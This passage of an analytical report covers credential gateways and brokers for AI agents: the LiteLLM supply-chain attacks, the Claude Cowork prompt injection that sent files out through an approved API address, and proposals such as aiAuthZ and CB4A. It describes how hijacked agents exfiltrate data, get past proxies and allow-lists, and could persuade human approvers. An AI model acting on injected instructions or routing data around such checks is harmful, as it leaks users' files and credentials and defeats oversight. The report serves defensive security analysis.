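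Better evidence appeared in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive of the stolen material. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the archive held 433,909 files (153 GB) linked to 2,488 business domains. The security company CloudSEK gives similar totals in *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), with more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines (the automated systems that test and package software). CloudSEK warns that its numbers are a reconstruction of what was exposed and do not show that malicious code ran in every pipeline. The pipeline figure may be too high even as a measure of exposure, because it nearly equals the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, and only 118,829 of those files were dumps from build machines.

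There is reasonable evidence that the campaign exposed about 2,500 organisations, but none of these figures shows how many LiteLLM gateways lost their provider keys.

### The gateway's keys and everything else on the machine

Hartman argues that the March attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated long-lived credentials in one place. He uses the incident to motivate his own broker design, the Credential Broker for Agents. His argument explains why LiteLLM is an attractive target, but it doesn't fit the March evidence very well. The malware took whatever secrets were on the machine, and most of the kinds it looked for have nothing to do with language models. A programmer who installed the library for an experiment could lose the keys to a company's servers without ever running a gateway.

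Many gateways were not compromised. LiteLLM reports that its official proxy image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components and did not use the poisoned packages. Its hosted service was also safe. But an operator who had installed the proxy from PyPI that day could lose the provider keys along with everything else. The large number of build-machine dumps in Hudson Rock's archive also suggests that much of the stolen material came from machines that happened to install or run a poisoned tool.

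The October release, version 1.107.0, was aimed more directly at gateways. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the release reached the public proxy images as well as PyPI, and that the malware tried to read stored credentials from the proxy's database. The security company Socket cautions that this shows what the attackers intended but does not prove they succeeded against any particular deployment. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected. About four and a half hours after data left the victims' systems, the attackers began checking whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to language models, which they could run at the victims' expense.

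Malicious code inside LiteLLM can bypass the gateway's access checks. LiteLLM can refuse a request for a model that the caller isn't allowed to use, but the malware reads the provider key and sends it to an attacker, who can then call the provider directly. Only limits that the provider enforces, such as a spending cap or a restriction on where the key works, still apply.

### Fifty agents and ten keys

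Suppose a company has 50 agents that each use 10 providers. It can give every agent its own 10 keys, give all of them copies of the same 10, or keep 10 keys in one gateway.

| Arrangement | Thief takes what one agent holds | Thief takes what the gateway holds |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own 10 keys (500 in all) | 10 provider keys, serving 1 agent | There is no gateway |
| All agents have copies of the same 10 keys | 10 provider keys, serving 50 agents | There is no gateway |
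| One gateway has 10 keys | 1 key to the gateway | 10 provider keys, serving 50 agents |

The gateway is better than giving every agent copies of the keys. Suppose each of 50 agents has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its secrets, and the gateway has the same chance. If every agent holds copies of all 10 keys, the probability that somebody steals them all within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With the gateway it is 1%, leaving aside misuse of the agents' keys to the gateway.

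The comparison is closer when each agent has its own provider keys. With 50 agents and a 1% annual chance of theft from each, thefts would expose an average of 0.5 agents' keys per year. A gateway with the same 1% risk has the same average loss, but a single theft exposes all 50 agents' keys. Central storage therefore lowers the expected loss only if the gateway is harder to compromise than a typical agent. It often should be, since it doesn't need to browse the web or run model-written code. Central storage can still be the wrong choice for a company that could survive losing one agent's keys but not every agent's.

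The calculation for separate agents assumes that thefts are independent, which is not true of a poisoned package. If all 50 agents contain LiteLLM as a library and update on the same morning, the attackers get all 500 keys. In March, a company in this position would have done worse than one that ran a single gateway from the official image. Spreading keys across agents protects against an attacker who has to break into each one separately, but it does little when they all install the same software.

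A central store also makes recovery easier, because staff have one list of keys to replace and one place to put the new ones. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the leaked keys in August, almost five months after the theft, and found that some still worked, although the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them.

### The key to the gateway

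After the provider keys move into a gateway, each agent still needs a credential, usually another key, to make requests through it. A thief who steals that credential can use the gateway much as the agent did, run up bills and perhaps reach data the agent had access to. The provider keys stay in the gateway, and the operator can cancel the stolen credential without interrupting the other 49 agents.

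How much the thief gains depends on what the gateway ties to that key. LiteLLM can restrict a key to certain models. The open-source gateway that the security company Tuskira released in October 2026 uses profiles to set what a caller may use. If the operator has not bound a key to a profile, whoever holds the key can name any profile in a request. In a company with 50 agents and unbound keys, a thief could steal the least protected agent's key and use it to request the most powerful agent's profile. The provider keys would be safe, but the thief could do almost as much damage with one agent key as by compromising the gateway. Binding each key to one profile prevents this, as long as the gateway's check works.

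Keys to gateways also leak in ordinary ways. In March, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed a bug, unrelated to the attack, that could write callers' keys to its logs in plain text, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. GitGuardian has also counted leaked keys for OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to many models, but it sells tools that detect leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

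The October attack also began with a leaked key, but to a separate LiteLLM product, not the gateway. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's own analysis, which replaced an earlier theory that the attackers had found tokens in log files. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the company's experimental platform for running agents. Staff noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and take the token the platform used to propose code changes on GitHub.

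Proposing a change needs little authority, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to all of its repositories. The attacker used it to obtain the tokens of two engineers. After March, LiteLLM had restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company relaxed this rule earlier in the week of the attack so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

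LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0, so a customer who checked the signature, as the company had recommended after March, would have accepted the malware. The FBI suggests waiting until a package is at least about seven days old before installing it. This rule would have kept out both sets of malicious packages, because PyPI removed them within hours. It also delays urgent security fixes by a week, unless someone makes an exception for them.

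## Claude Cowork: files sent out through a destination that had to stay open

In January 2026, security researchers showed that an attacker could get files out of Claude Cowork by sending them to a destination its gateway had approved. The gateway was a network proxy with a list of approved destinations, and it was running the code Anthropic had written. The poisoned LiteLLM releases, by contrast, did their damage because attackers had changed LiteLLM's code.

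### A virtual machine with one folder in it

A Cowork user chooses a folder on their computer as the workspace and asks for something like a summary of the reports in it, which Claude produces by writing and running code. Claude Code had relied on programmers to approve each command. Most office workers can't judge what a shell command will do, so Anthropic decided not to rely on their approval in Cowork and wanted limits that hold whatever the user approves.

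The first version therefore ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and file system. The only parts of the real computer visible inside it were the workspace and a folder of Claude's settings. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, in the real operating system's password keychain. The virtual machine got a separate token for a single session, with a narrower scope than the user's login. Cancelling the token does not affect that login.

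The proxy checked the destination of outgoing traffic against a list of allowed destinations. Its authority consisted of the connections it could open, and it needed no key to a mailbox or a bank account. Any code running in the machine could use the proxy, whether Claude had written that code for the user's task or because of an injected instruction. Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, had to be on the list because Cowork cannot work without it.

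Anthropic designed all this assuming that Claude would eventually misbehave. A hijacked Claude could damage the workspace, but it wasn't supposed to reach anything else until the user added connectors, which link Cowork to outside services such as email. That boundary may have gaps, since Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reported in July that researchers had used Cowork to reach files on a Mac and that Anthropic had only partially mitigated the problem.

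### An upload to an approved address

The security company PromptArmor documented the January attack two days after Cowork's preview release, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the attack a "creative workaround". In Anthropic's account, a malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The Decoder reports that the attack required no user approval and also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

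Most of the design worked as intended. The attacker got nothing from outside the workspace, and the user's credentials did not leak. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy let the upload through because its destination, Anthropic's API, was on the list of allowed destinations.

A confused deputy normally misuses its own credential, but here the attacker supplied a valid key whose owner was entitled to upload files to the associated account. Keeping the user's keys away from the agent could not have prevented the attack, which required only the user's files and a way to send them out. The proxy did not check the supplied key, which determined whose account received the files.

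PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already disclosed this weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but never fixed it. If that is right, Anthropic describes its own role too favorably when it lists the incident among the risks it "missed".

Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because approving the API's address had also approved uploads to any Anthropic account. Such a grant covers every function of a service and potentially every account on it, so it is much wider than the single-file capabilities Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler. An administrator who approves a code host so an agent can download a library may also be letting the agent publish there.

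In its guidance for companies that run Claude Code in their own sandboxes, Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any approved domain, and that domains for which the agent has broad credentials need particular care. After the Cowork incident, the second warning looks too narrow, because attackers can supply their own credentials.

The mistake was in the rule the proxy enforced. The proxy did what Anthropic had designed it to do, and a mature product with the same list would have let the same upload through. Anthropic also advises engineers to be wary of custom components, since widely used ones, such as the virtual machine software, held up while the proxy it had built itself failed. That advice is sensible in general but fits this case less well.

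### Checking the key as well as the address

Anthropic could not take its own API off the list, so it added a proxy that examines requests to the API more closely. Web traffic is normally encrypted, and a proxy that only forwards it can read little more than the destination's name. The new proxy therefore ends the encrypted connection inside the virtual machine, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the API.

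Next, it checks the credential and passes only requests that carry the token Cowork issued to this machine for this session, so it rejects the attacker's key even though the key is valid. It also blocks headers (instructions attached to a request) that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from another address, presumably because data could also leave through such a fetch.

The proxy sits inside the machine because Anthropic's server can't distinguish between an upload from a hijacked Cowork session using the attacker's key and an upload from the attacker's own program, which Anthropic has no reason to refuse. Inside the machine, the proxy can identify the request as coming from a Cowork session, so it should carry that session's token.

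The drawback of this location is that the proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the code it is meant to restrain. Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, only two of which would still work if an agent gained full administrator rights there. The new proxy is presumably not one of those two. The fix therefore blocks uploads to other Anthropic accounts only if all traffic to the API goes through the proxy and code in the machine cannot disable it.

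A proxy outside the machine could also make the distinction if it were the machine's only outbound route. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes this arrangement for cloud sessions, which have since become the default. Each session has a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and all its traffic must pass through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure. The overview mentions that this proxy has a list of approved destinations, but it doesn't mention a check of whose token a request carries.

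The token check also covers only one service. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, a security vendor's analysis, the proxy in the desktop version decrypts only traffic to Anthropic's API. Connections to GitHub and two public package indexes pass through the proxy still encrypted. If one of those services accepts uploads from any account holder, the same kind of attack might work there.

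### Ways out that bypass the proxy

Both proxies handle network traffic from the code that Claude runs. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* notes that the network settings do not apply to web search, web fetch (the tool that opens pages), or tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to software. They also do not apply to the extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. Anthropic also moved MCP servers on the user's computer out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to talk to local programs such as databases.

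If a user has enabled an email connector, a hijacked agent can email a workspace file to an outsider without going through the network proxy. In cloud sessions, Anthropic's servers make the connector calls and keep the connector's token out of the sandbox, but this does not stop the agent from sending such an email. Anthropic tells users that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does.

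Several controls make misuse of these tools less likely. Web fetch can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which should make it harder for an agent to send data out by putting it in a web address. In organisations, members must by default approve, once per task, connector tools that can make changes, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Monitoring is harder because the isolation that contains Claude also keeps out the security software companies install on their computers. Anthropic first offered logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, and is now testing a way to run that software inside the local virtual machine.

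Uploading a file to a stranger's Anthropic account is thus blocked, while the risk of sending one through the user's own mail connector is only mitigated. The user turned the connector on so Claude could send mail, and some of that mail will need attachments.

### Who is asking, and with which arguments

A gateway in front of the mail connector could check the details of each message, much as the repaired proxy checks the key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that checks both who is making a call and what the call contains. It runs on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent cannot rewrite the gateway's rules, as OpenClaw's agent once could.

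To establish who is asking, aiAuthZ gives each user a secret key, and the user's software signs every message with it. The signature is an HMAC, a short code that only someone with the key can compute. It covers five items:

- the user's identifier
- the session
- a fingerprint of the message text
- a random number that works only once
- the time

The gateway rejects a message if its signature does not match, its time falls outside a 300-second window, or its random number has appeared before. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message in its session, and the gateway applies the permissions of the user who signed that message. A statement in a document that the owner has approved a transfer does not change those permissions.

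The call then has to pass three checks. The first compares the user's role (owner, member, guest or system) with the roles that may use the tool. The second compares any file paths, web addresses and message recipients in the arguments with lists, and caps the amount of data the agent may write. The third limits how often the agent may use each tool. Under the default policy, only the owner can use shell, file or email tools, and the list of permitted web addresses is empty.

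Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that had email, chat and shell access. Each model faced each attack five times and failed the test for that attack if it made even one dangerous call. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. The gateway then blocked every dangerous call, taking at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

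That perfect score is weak evidence about prompt injection. The policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, and the test treated the caller as someone else, so the refusals followed directly from the rules. Kodathala acknowledges this and instead stresses that the outcome was the same for every model.

In a more informative comparison from the same study, the full design blocked all nine cases, while a version that checked arguments but not identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the owner might legitimately have wanted, and a gateway that ignores identity has to either allow that request from both people or refuse it from both. Kodathala wrote the weaker version to imitate a rival design, so the result shows the value of checking identity but does not measure the rival's actual software.

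All of those are problems of excess permission. A test on banking tasks from AgentDojo is closer to the Cowork incident, because the injected text acts through the user's own account and the signature cannot distinguish the attacker's calls from the user's. The gateway relied instead on a list of known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the attacker's text produced from Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but no attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so the test could not show a reduction in successful attacks. Both models' scores on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. A drop of 20 percentage points from one payment suggests there were only about five ordinary tasks, so the result is better evidence that the gateway can block legitimate work than of how often it does.

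The gateway also has to be the only route to the tools. In trials with two agent programs, Kodathala left the programs' own shell, file and web tools switched on, and the model used those, so the gateway never received the calls. aiAuthZ includes a program that checks for overlapping tools, but the operator has to run it and turn those tools off.

### Permitted tool, permitted arguments

Kodathala states that the main limit of the design is that "a permitted tool invoked with permitted arguments is permitted". An injection that acts under the user's own authority is restricted only by the limits on arguments and frequency. A series of calls can also do harm even if each call would be permitted on its own. For example, an agent may have good reason to read a client's order history and to email a customer, but doing one after the other can disclose the history to the wrong person.

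This limit applies to any gateway that decides by rule, because a rule can only separate requests that differ in a detail the gateway can check. The harmful Cowork upload seemed to have no such detail until Anthropic built a proxy that could read the key. Only one key was correct, so Anthropic could then block the upload with little disruption to ordinary work.

The content of a message usually has no such detail. A false promise of a refund can use the same words as a true one, and classifiers both miss harmful messages and flag legitimate ones. So if legitimate work requires free text on a permitted path, a designer can only mitigate the harm the text might do.

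One objection is that software could track where the text came from. Kodathala mentions CaMeL, a design that works out the flow of data from the user's request and attaches permissions that control tool calls. Such a system might mark an order history as belonging to one client and keep it out of messages to anyone else, without judging what the message means. That would be an improvement if the marks survived the model's rewriting of the text. But it would not catch a false promise of a refund, which need not contain anybody else's data. Kodathala did not test aiAuthZ against CaMeL, so how much the two differ in practice is unknown.

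### Tightening the rules for a support agent

Suppose the support agent from the earlier example is allowed to email customers. It starts with an open internet connection and a token for the support mailbox. Its designer then adds three restrictions, one at a time.

| The gateway permits only | Legitimate work given up | What a harmful message could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Destination: connections to the mail provider | Looking up a parcel on a courier's website | Carry any file the agent can read to any email address |
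| Recipient: mail to the address on the customer's record | Copying in the courier, or answering a customer who writes from a new address | Show the customer another client's data, or link to a fake payment page |
| Template: one of 32 fixed texts, with blanks that the gateway fills from that customer's record | Answering anything the texts do not cover, including most complaints | Tell the customer that an order has been cancelled when it has not |

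The first restriction leaves the company with the same weakness Cowork had in January, because the approved mail provider will deliver to anyone. The second is like Anthropic's repair but more disruptive. Cowork could require its own session token because it needed no other key, whereas customers do write from new addresses.

If the agent may also update customer records, a hijacked agent can replace a customer's address with the attacker's and then send mail to it. The gateway would permit both calls, and together they defeat the recipient check. The designer can prevent this by leaving address changes to staff, which gives them more work.

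Templates block replies that contain another client's order history, as long as the gateway fills the blanks from the right record. But the choice of template can still carry information. With 32 templates, each choice conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A 16-digit card number contains at most log₂ 10¹⁶, or about 53 bits, so an attacker who is also a customer would need 11 messages to receive it, assuming the agent can read the number and uses the attacker's code to choose templates. A limit of three messages per complaint would cap the leak at 15 bits per complaint.

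Few attackers would go to that trouble when one false cancellation notice can already do harm. The designer could also remove the cancellation template, but then staff would have to write to every customer whose order really had been cancelled.

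## Credential Broker for Agents: an Internet-Draft that lists its remaining risks

A gateway can also limit an agent by giving it a credential that grants few permissions and expires soon. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, proposes a broker built on this idea. An appendix lists the threats he considered and the risk he expects to remain from each.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, submitted it as an individual in March 2026. It expired on 30 September 2026, apparently without a successor. Sweeney's separate individual draft, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026), names CB4A as the closest work in architecture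 but is not a revision of it. Hartman reports no test results, so his draft can show which risks a careful design leaves open but not how well the broker would perform.

### One Slack message through the broker

In the draft's example, an agent has to post a weekly summary in the #engineering channel of a company's Slack. A user gave the instruction earlier, but the agent sends the request to the broker, and the user does not have to be present.

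SPIRE, an existing system that verifies which program is running on which machine, first gives the agent an identity certificate that lasts an hour by default. The agent then fills in a form called a Task Request Envelope, which lists the service (Slack), the operation (posting a message), the channel, the scope, a lifetime of 60 seconds and the reason ("Post weekly standup summary"). The agent signs the form and sends it to the broker.

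The broker has two main parts. The Policy Decision Point checks the agent's identity, compares the request with the company's policy and the agent's past behaviour, and decides whether a person must approve it. A request to post a weekly summary would probably pass automatically. The Policy Decision Point then sends a signed approval to the Credential Delivery Point, which fetches the stored Slack credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a token with the approved scope, and erases the credential from its memory. The agent receives the token and posts the message to Slack directly.

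The token stops working after 60 seconds. Nobody can renew it, so the agent has to prove its identity again to get another. A log records the steps from request to expiry, and neither part of the broker can change existing entries. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no tokens.

### Why one component decides and another delivers

The decision component has to process a form written by the agent, and a manipulated agent might fill it with values designed to exploit a bug. If that component also held the credentials, a successful exploit could expose them. The delivery component receives only signed approvals, which give an attacker fewer ways to exploit a bug, and it isn't supposed to make any decisions.

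This separation is better at keeping the stored credentials secret than at preventing their misuse. An attacker who takes over the decision component cannot read the Slack credential, but can sign approvals. If the attacker has also compromised one agent to receive the tokens, they could access anything the stored credentials cover. Hartman acknowledges in the table of trust boundaries that this attacker gains control of approvals.

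The decision component must also ignore the agent's stated reason, which is for investigators to read afterwards. This rule is sensible because an agent that has obeyed an injected instruction may be able to write a convincing reason.

### Injecting, minting or handing over the key

The Slack example uses token minting, which Hartman calls model B. He also describes credential injection (model A) and, as a last resort, giving the agent the real key and revoking it afterwards (model C).

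| Model | What the agent receives | Main strengths | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: injection | No credential for the target service | Works with any service; the gateway can inspect every request | An extra network hop per call; the gateway must understand each service's format |
| B: minting | A token that lasts seconds or minutes | The agent calls the service directly, so the broker is not a bottleneck | The agent holds a usable token; the service must support minting, and its scopes may be coarse |
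| C: real key, revoked later | The long-lived key | Simple; works without short-lived tokens | The key stays valid if revocation fails |

Hartman recommends minting as the main model and discourages model C. Model C also contradicts the abstract's promise that agents never hold real long-lived credentials. Failed revocation is a real danger, since some keys from the LiteLLM theft still worked months later.

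The draft rates the blast radius of credential injection as minimal, which is fair for a compromised agent, but a compromised gateway can expose every credential it injects. The draft also lists the gateway as a single point of failure under injection but not under minting. With 60-second tokens, this difference nearly disappears. The broker refuses requests whenever one of its main components is down, so every agent that depends on it stops within about a minute of a failure.

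A minted token is normally a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. To prevent a thief from using it, Hartman adds DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard from 2023 that ties a token to its intended sender. The agent creates a pair of keys and gives the public key to the broker, which binds the token to that key. For each request, the agent signs a short proof with its private key, and the target service verifies both the proof and the token. Somebody who finds the token in a log file can't produce the proof without the private key.

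DPoP does not help if the thief also copies the private key, which may be in the same memory as the token. It also does not stop a hijacked agent, which signs its requests correctly. Surapani and colleagues say that tokens of this kind make replay harder but do not prove that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose.

### The argument for injection

In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta argues that Hartman's recommendation is backward for most companies and that injection should come first. Posta writes for agentgateway, an open-source gateway that Solo.io also sells in a commercial edition.

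The main practical objection is that DPoP works only if one service issues a bound token and the target service checks the proof on every request. According to Posta, GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most tokens for business software get no such check, so a stolen copy still works. Even a short-lived token is a reusable secret, and people are trying to avoid trusting the system with those.

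Many services also can't mint the tokens the broker needs. Posta's examples are GitHub, Slack, Salesforce and Jira, where a company login can't simply be exchanged for a user's token. The user has to consent in a browser, and the gateway then has to store the result. Hartman lists a way to mint GitHub tokens, but they belong to an installed app, not to a particular user. His table names no method specific to Slack, so the draft's own Slack example might have to fall back on injection.

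Posta's post promotes Solo's commercial product, which implements injection. It repeats the three strengths the draft lists for this model but none of the four weaknesses, though it plainly states that the gateway's token store becomes a high-value target. The commercial interest doesn't make the point about DPoP wrong, but it is a reason to look elsewhere for the model's drawbacks.

In practice the two sides are closer than they seem. Hartman also requires DPoP, and sends requests through an injecting proxy when a target service does not support DPoP. If Posta is right that few services support it, a company that followed the full draft would use injection most of the time. The draft's minimum deployment, however, includes minting but leaves DPoP and the proxy for a later stage. Hartman calls this minimum a complete system, but it gives agents plain bearer tokens, so Posta's criticism applies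 to it in full.

Speed is the best argument for minting tokens, but only when the agent uses each token many times. To post one message, the agent has to contact the broker and then Slack, so it saves little time over sending the message through a gateway. An agent that makes hundreds of calls saves much more, but the broker cannot inspect those calls.

An injecting gateway can check every call, and a broker can apply the same idea to actions other than web requests. The prototype broker in *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) also performs actions on remote machines itself, so the agent never receives the login key. Injection therefore seems the better default for services with broad or easily copied tokens. Minting makes more sense on the large cloud platforms, which can enforce a narrow scope themselves, as AWS does with session policies (Red Hat, *The last mile*).

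### Six hundred requests in a minute

At 10 requests a second, a 60-second token allows 60 × 10 = 600 requests before it expires. If each request returns 100 customer records, an attacker could collect 60,000. The target service may have a lower rate limit. The broker can't impose one on these calls, because the agent makes them directly.

The short lifetime mainly limits a thief who has copied the token. A hijacked agent still has its identity certificate and can ask for another token when the old one expires. If the broker keeps approving these requests automatically, the agent can make 36,000 calls in an hour. The comparison with past behaviour might stop it, unless the agent normally works at that rate.

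In an article about the draft, Hartman describes an agent that reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, files tickets in Jira and notifies staff on Slack. He argues that an attacker who compromises the agent while it holds a token for the AWS data cannot move on to the other services, because those credentials do not exist yet. That is true if the attacker has stolen only the token, but a hijacked agent can request the other credentials, all of which it needs for its normal job. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which tests a similar broker, describes the limit more exactly: a stolen token is useless outside the agent's identity, but a fully hijacked agent can still use whatever the broker has granted it.

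Limiting the number of calls a token allows can be more effective than shortening its life. In Sweeney's design, the agent's token works only at a delegation server, which holds the real credential and makes the calls. One example token in that draft allows only 10 calls, even with the recommended lifetime of 15 minutes, while Hartman's allows 600.

The broker may also try to revoke a token early, for example after detecting misuse. Revocation can be delayed because many services reuse the result of an earlier check for a while, and network faults can hold up the revocation message. Hartman concedes that some delay is unavoidable when minted tokens are used with such services. If a service rechecks a token only every 30 seconds, a hijacked agent could make up to 300 more requests after the broker revokes the token.

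A gateway that injects credentials can stop forwarding requests as soon as it learns of the problem. Sweeney requires the delegation server to invalidate a token within one second, and any tokens derived from it within five. At 10 requests a second, up to 10 more requests could go through on the original token and 50 on a derived one. These are targets in a draft, and nobody has yet shown that a large deployment meets them.

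### Eleven threats and what remains

The draft's abstract mentions ten threats, but the appendix lists eleven, presumably because Hartman added the last one later. The table sorts them by how much the remaining risk could change.

| Threat | What Hartman expects to remain | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text in the agent's stated reason | Nothing, if the software follows the specification | Removed by design |
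| Malicious values that exploit the policy software | Little, if programmers implement it correctly | Shrinks with effort |
| Theft of a token | Theft of the token and its private key together | Shrinks with effort |
| Several compromised agents combining their access | A learning period in new deployments | Shrinks with effort |
| Tampering with the log | Compromise of both the broker and the log | Shrinks with effort |
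| Staff creating undocumented ways around the broker | A problem of governance | Shrinks with effort |
| Impersonation of an approver | Theft of the approver's physical security key | Shrinks with effort |
| An agent bypassing the broker | Machines with weak network separation | Shrinks with effort |
| Approval bypass and fatigue | Human error | Technical controls cannot fully solve it |
| Slow revocation | A delay at services that remember earlier checks | Always present with minting |
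| Compromise of the broker | The stored credential in memory during minting | "Irreducible" with minting |

Part of the one threat that the draft's design supposedly removes remains. Under the draft, software must ignore the agent's stated reason, but human approvers see it, so a manipulated agent can still use it to persuade them. To avoid a similar problem, Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier that approves Claude Code's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision.

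A larger omission is that none of the eleven entries squarely covers a hijacked agent that gets a properly approved token and uses it for the wrong purpose, though the entry on approval bypass comes closest. Elsewhere Hartman recognises that even short-lived tokens can allow significant damage, and recommends monitoring how agents use them. Monitoring might catch 600 unusual requests, but it is unlikely to catch one false message in #engineering, where the agent is supposed to post. The design therefore only mitigates this kind of misuse, although it does block theft of the long-lived Slack credential from the agent as long as the agent cannot reach the vault.

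### Testing the minting window

Hartman calls the time the stored credential spends in memory irreducible. He tries to keep this window short by having the delivery component fetch the credential, mint the token and erase the credential at once.

This helps against an attacker who sees the component's memory only briefly, perhaps through a crash report. If the broker mints 100 tokens a day from one credential and each takes 50 milliseconds, the credential is in memory for 5 seconds a day. A snapshot taken at a random moment would have about a 0.006% chance of containing it.

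The delivery component has permission to fetch credentials from the vault, so an attacker who can run code inside it can fetch them at any time, or mint new tokens without an approved request. The component is supposed to demand a signed approval first, but an attacker who controls it can skip that check, and the draft does not require the vault to repeat it. The table of trust boundaries describes this risk better than the appendix does, stating that compromise of the delivery component yields active credentials, limited by the vault's access policies.

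The residual risk is therefore larger than the appendix suggests, but much of it can be reduced. In the second part of the agentgateway series, Posta compares three ways to protect a store of encrypted tokens from the software that reads it. In all three, a master key protects the keys to the individual entries.

If the master key sits in the same cluster of machines as that software, an attacker can copy it once and decrypt the whole store offline, including entries added later. If Amazon's key management service holds the master key, the software must send Amazon a request each time it reads an entry. An attacker can still decrypt the whole store through these requests, but they appear in a log, and an administrator can cut off access.

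In the strictest arrangement, the software has no standing permission to decrypt. A separate broker grants permission for one user's entry at a time, after verifying the user's login and a proof signed by the gateway. The proof expires after about 30 seconds and works only once. An attacker has to compromise both the software and the broker to read the store at will.

An attacker who controls only the software can still take the tokens that real requests unlock. If 1,000 users have stored tokens and 200 of them make a request on the first day, the attacker gets at most those 200 users' tokens that day. The number grows the longer the attacker stays. A stored entry can also include a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens later.

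Some platforms allow the stored secret to be removed altogether. Hartman's article recommends workload identity federation, in which a cloud platform accepts a program's verified identity instead of a long-lived key. The memory window would then contain no such key, but a compromised delivery component could still request tokens. So only the authority to obtain a working credential for a legitimate request seems irreducible, and whoever controls the component with that authority can misuse it at least once.

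### When a person has to approve

Hartman's broker sends each request to one of three approval tiers:

- Low-risk requests that match policy and past behaviour pass automatically, in under 10 milliseconds.
- Moderate-risk requests go to a person's device, and the broker denies them if nobody answers within five minutes by default.
- High-risk requests, such as destructive or administrative ones, need a person to confirm with a strong second factor, for example a physical security key. Codes sent by text message are not enough.

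In a company, the request should go to the team that owns the agent, since its members know what the agent normally does. To reduce approval fatigue, Hartman's broker limits how many requests an agent can make in a given time, flags unusual patterns and imposes a pause after several consecutive approvals. It also tests approvers with harmless requests made to look suspicious.

Limits on the number of requests help most when approvers are attentive. An approver who catches 90% of bad requests has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of approving at least one of ten independent bad requests. Allowing only one request reduces this to 10%. If the approver catches only 10% of bad requests, even a single one succeeds 90% of the time.

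*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested such limits with simulated approvers. Flooding an approver with requests always succeeded without limits. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials under the designs that tied approval to a specific effect. Real people may do better or worse than the simulated approvers.

Past approvals can also be a poor guide for the broker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a broker's record of normal behaviour includes access approved for those reasons, it could start to approve similar requests automatically.

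### What the 93% figure shows

Anthropic found that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's prompts. This shows that people seldom refuse, but not how often they approve something harmful. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user refuses 70, the approval rate is 93% whether those 70 include all 10 harmful requests or none of them. A reviewer who refused only the 10 harmful requests would have approved 99%.

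Measuring attention requires inserting requests that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the prompt for one command was replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate.

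Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the rate to 89.6%.

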